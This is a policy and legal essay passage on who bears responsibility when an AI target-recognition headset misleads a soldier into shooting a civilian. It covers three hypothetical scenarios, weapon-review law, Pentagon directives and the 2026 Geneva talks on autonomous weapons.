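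Suppliers have considerable protection in American courts. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter's escape hatch, the Supreme Court held that a military contractor isn't liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that the contractor knew about but the government didn't. The last condition gives companies a strong reason to report faults.

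### One shooting in three versions

The resident, the broom and the window are the same in each version below. Only the information available beforehand changes.

In the first version, the red box is false and the leader has three seconds to decide. The leader bears little blame if someone has just fired from that building and the instructors taught that a red box means a threat. The leader bears more if the street is calm and the rules prohibit firing on a box alone. An honest mistake would probably not be a war crime in either case, but it might well be negligence in the second.

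The commander has to explain why the squad was using the software's boxes in a town where most of them are wrong, and whether anyone had told the squad leader about the errors. The developer has a good defence if the software made no more errors than the test report predicted, but that defence is weak if the report did not cover use at dusk. The state has to answer for its soldier's shot, but whether it violated the law depends on whether it took feasible precautions in training and planning as well as when the soldier fired.

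This version suits the responsibility gap argument best. Everyone may have acted reasonably, and the resident may simply have been among the 5% of cases the software is known to get wrong. Even then, someone approved that error rate for that street, and it is fair to ask them why. If the inquiry looked only at the leader's three seconds, it would be a clear case of a moral crumple zone.

In the second version, the software correctly labels the object "tool, probably not a weapon", but the leader overrides the warning and fires. How much the correct label counts against the leader depends on what the leader knew about the warning's reliability. If the same label had appeared on two rifles that morning, ignoring it was understandable. If it had been right all month, the leader needs a good reason for ignoring it, such as having seen a muzzle flash at the window. A leader who believed the label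 and fired anyway could not claim a mistake of fact and could be guilty of a war crime.

The commander could be at fault for leaving a display in use after soldiers had learned from experience to ignore it. The developer's system gave a correct warning, but the developer may have put it in small grey letters at the edge of the view. The state has a harder case to defend than in the first version because its own equipment had correctly identified the broom. That doesn't prove a violation, since Article 57 requires a soldier to stop when it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, and one label from an unreliable system may not make it apparent.

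The leader had information and could have refused to fire, so there is little room for a responsibility gap here. But the audit trail will show a correct warning followed by a resident's death, and an investigator judging in hindsight may forget that the leader didn't know the warning was correct. If armies punish soldiers who wrongly override the display but excuse those who wrongly follow it, soldiers will learn to follow it. Armies should judge both mistakes by what the soldier could have known at the time.

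In the third version, an update a month earlier made the software draw boxes around brooms and rakes at dusk. The developer knows about the fault, and the brigade has two written reports of it. An officer could turn the boxes off until a fix arrives, but leaves them on and doesn't tell the squads. The leader sees the box and fires.

In this case, the leader probably deserves the least blame and the officer the most. The officer had time, information and the power to act, so the third premise of the gap argument is false. Yet the officer may not be a war criminal. Command responsibility requires a crime by the leader. To convict the officer directly, a prosecutor would generally have to show intent, or awareness that such a death would occur in the ordinary course of events. Knowing about a higher risk may not be enough. Charges under national law for neglect of duty or negligent killing seem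 more realistic.

The developer's position depends on what it told the army and when. It would have trouble using the *Boyle* defence if it hid the fault, but has a much better case if it reported the fault and offered a fix, particularly if the army delayed installing it. The state's excuse is weaker here than in the other two versions, because its own officials knew about the fault and could have prevented the shot by warning the squads.

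Known problems are common enough to make this version realistic. In October 2026 GAO reported on a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, which included tools that identify targets. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in service, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and an identified risk isn't necessarily an unrepaired fault. But if nobody monitors a system, soldiers' reports of bad boxes may never reach anyone who can switch them off.

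### Whether the display counts as a weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" and determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The Protocol doesn't define these terms. On a narrow reading, the goggles are not a weapon because, like binoculars, they only help the soldier see. On a broader reading, the rifle, the sight that sends its picture to the headset, and the software that marks people to aim at form one system that lawyers should review as a whole.

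The broader reading seems better for the red box, because the box can change who gets shot. It would be excessive for a map or a repair manual. All of these can run on the same headset, so the need for a review should depend on the function, not the hardware. Otherwise an army could have its lawyers approve a map display, then add target recognition in a software update without asking them again. No rule prohibits a recogniser just because most of its alarms in a busy town are false, but the reviewers could approve it on the condition that soldiers there never fire on the basis of a box alone.

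The United States has its own requirement for legal reviews in Directive 3000.09, which raises the same problem of definition. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that "are not weapon systems". Yet its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes one that uses autonomy for "cuing potential targets to operators", which is what the red box does. Whether the directive covers the headset therefore depends on whether the headset is part of a weapon system. The Pentagon's dictionary, which the directive refers to, defines a weapon system as a weapon with the related equipment it requires to be self-sufficient. A lawyer could argue that the headset falls outside this definition because a rifle fires without it, or that it falls inside because it is linked to the rifle sight.

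| What the equipment does | Likely position under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Shows a map or a repair manual | Outside |
| Sends an unarmed drone to look through the window | Outside |
| Draws a red box and links to the rifle sight | Disputed, semi-autonomous if it is part of a weapon system |
| Orders an armed drone to fire at a person the leader chose | Semi-autonomous, no special senior review |
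| Orders an armed drone to clear the street | Autonomous, senior review normally required |

The last row follows from the directive's definition of a target group. An operator can select a particular formation of tanks but not a general class of targets. "Everyone armed in this street" looks more like a class, so the drone would be selecting the targets. Three senior officials would have to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before it entered service, though the deputy secretary of defense could waive this requirement if there were an urgent military need.

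If the headset counted as semi-autonomous, it would avoid that review but still have to meet the directive's other requirements. The Department of Defense would have to test it realistically against an adaptive enemy, certify that soldiers were trained to use it, monitor it for changes that call for more testing, and make its display easy to understand, with transparent feedback on the system's status. The directive also lists "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of failure, so it covers accidents in which neither the soldier nor the software is defective. Squad leaders would benefit from these requirements even if their goggles were not legally part of a weapon, and the Army could choose to apply them in that case too.

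### Pentagon policy in 2026

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update within 90 days and a yearly review after that. The deadline was 3 September, but as of early December there appears to be no public replacement for the January 2023 text.

The memorandum says that commanders and heads of agencies remain responsible and accountable, but that passage is about censorship, unlawful surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, not wrongful shots. Another provision, which could matter more to the squad, requires that no company be able to disable or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from a supplier switching off their equipment. But it also means that a supplier with a fix for the broom fault may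 have to wait for an official to approve it, and the official then shares responsibility for any delay.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update. He asked what would protect soldiers if the new version sped up delivery, shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) had already called the old version an inadequate response to the legal and accountability problems of autonomous weapons.

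Other Pentagon policies have moved towards more autonomy. In January, Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Liang. This led to a dispute with Anthropic, which wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its models for fully autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans. The company later sued over the government's response, as AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports.

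In April the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine without announcing it. Humans initiate actions today, but the doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. According to NDTV, it warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and says that commanders remain responsible for following the law of war, whatever automated tool they use. Commanders may well accept that responsibility, but as AI initiates more actions, they can do less to influence the actions they are responsible for.

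Congress has considered firmer rules. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June would require "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record its target selection data and logic. The bill would also create a central store of reports on failures and near misses. If soldiers' reports about the broom fault went into it, officials would find it much harder to say later that nobody knew. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. Liang described the Senate rules' path through Congress as uncertain.

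### The Geneva decision

Governments have argued about autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026 its members agreed in Geneva to start drafting an international instrument. A group of government experts has two years to develop it and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

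The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty at once. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict other autonomous weapons. Its objection is partly ethical. As Madison and colleagues summarise its view, killing should involve human intent and not be reduced to an algorithmic process.

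Many governments also want binding rules. In October, 163 states supported a resolution in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that called for negotiations. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting them in Geneva, as NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warned before the conference that autonomous weapons could become entrenched in military practice before any law restricted them.

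The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and have long argued that the existing law of war is sufficient. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The White House memorandum says that AI can make operations more precise and so reduce harm to civilians, and that America's competitors are developing autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. The worry about competitors is reasonable, but it is a better argument against unilateral limits than against a treaty that would bind the competitors too. The claim about precision depends on error rates, which armies rarely publish.

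All of this concerns autonomous weapons, so it doesn't cover the squad leader's goggles. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), the general law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. It also applies to the leader's shot. But the planned instrument probably won't limit how often the red box may be wrong or set a minimum time for the leader to check it.

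If states followed the Red Cross and banned autonomous weapons that target people, a drone that recognised a gunman and fired would be illegal. But an army could still put the same recognition software in a headset, give the soldier one second to press a button, and call the system advisory. The resident with the broom would be in almost the same danger. The expert group's earlier draft, from May 2025, might help because it included measures to detect and reduce automation bias, according to Kahn and colleagues. If the final instrument specifies how much time and information a person needs before an approval counts as human control, states would at least find it harder to avoid the rules by adding a button.
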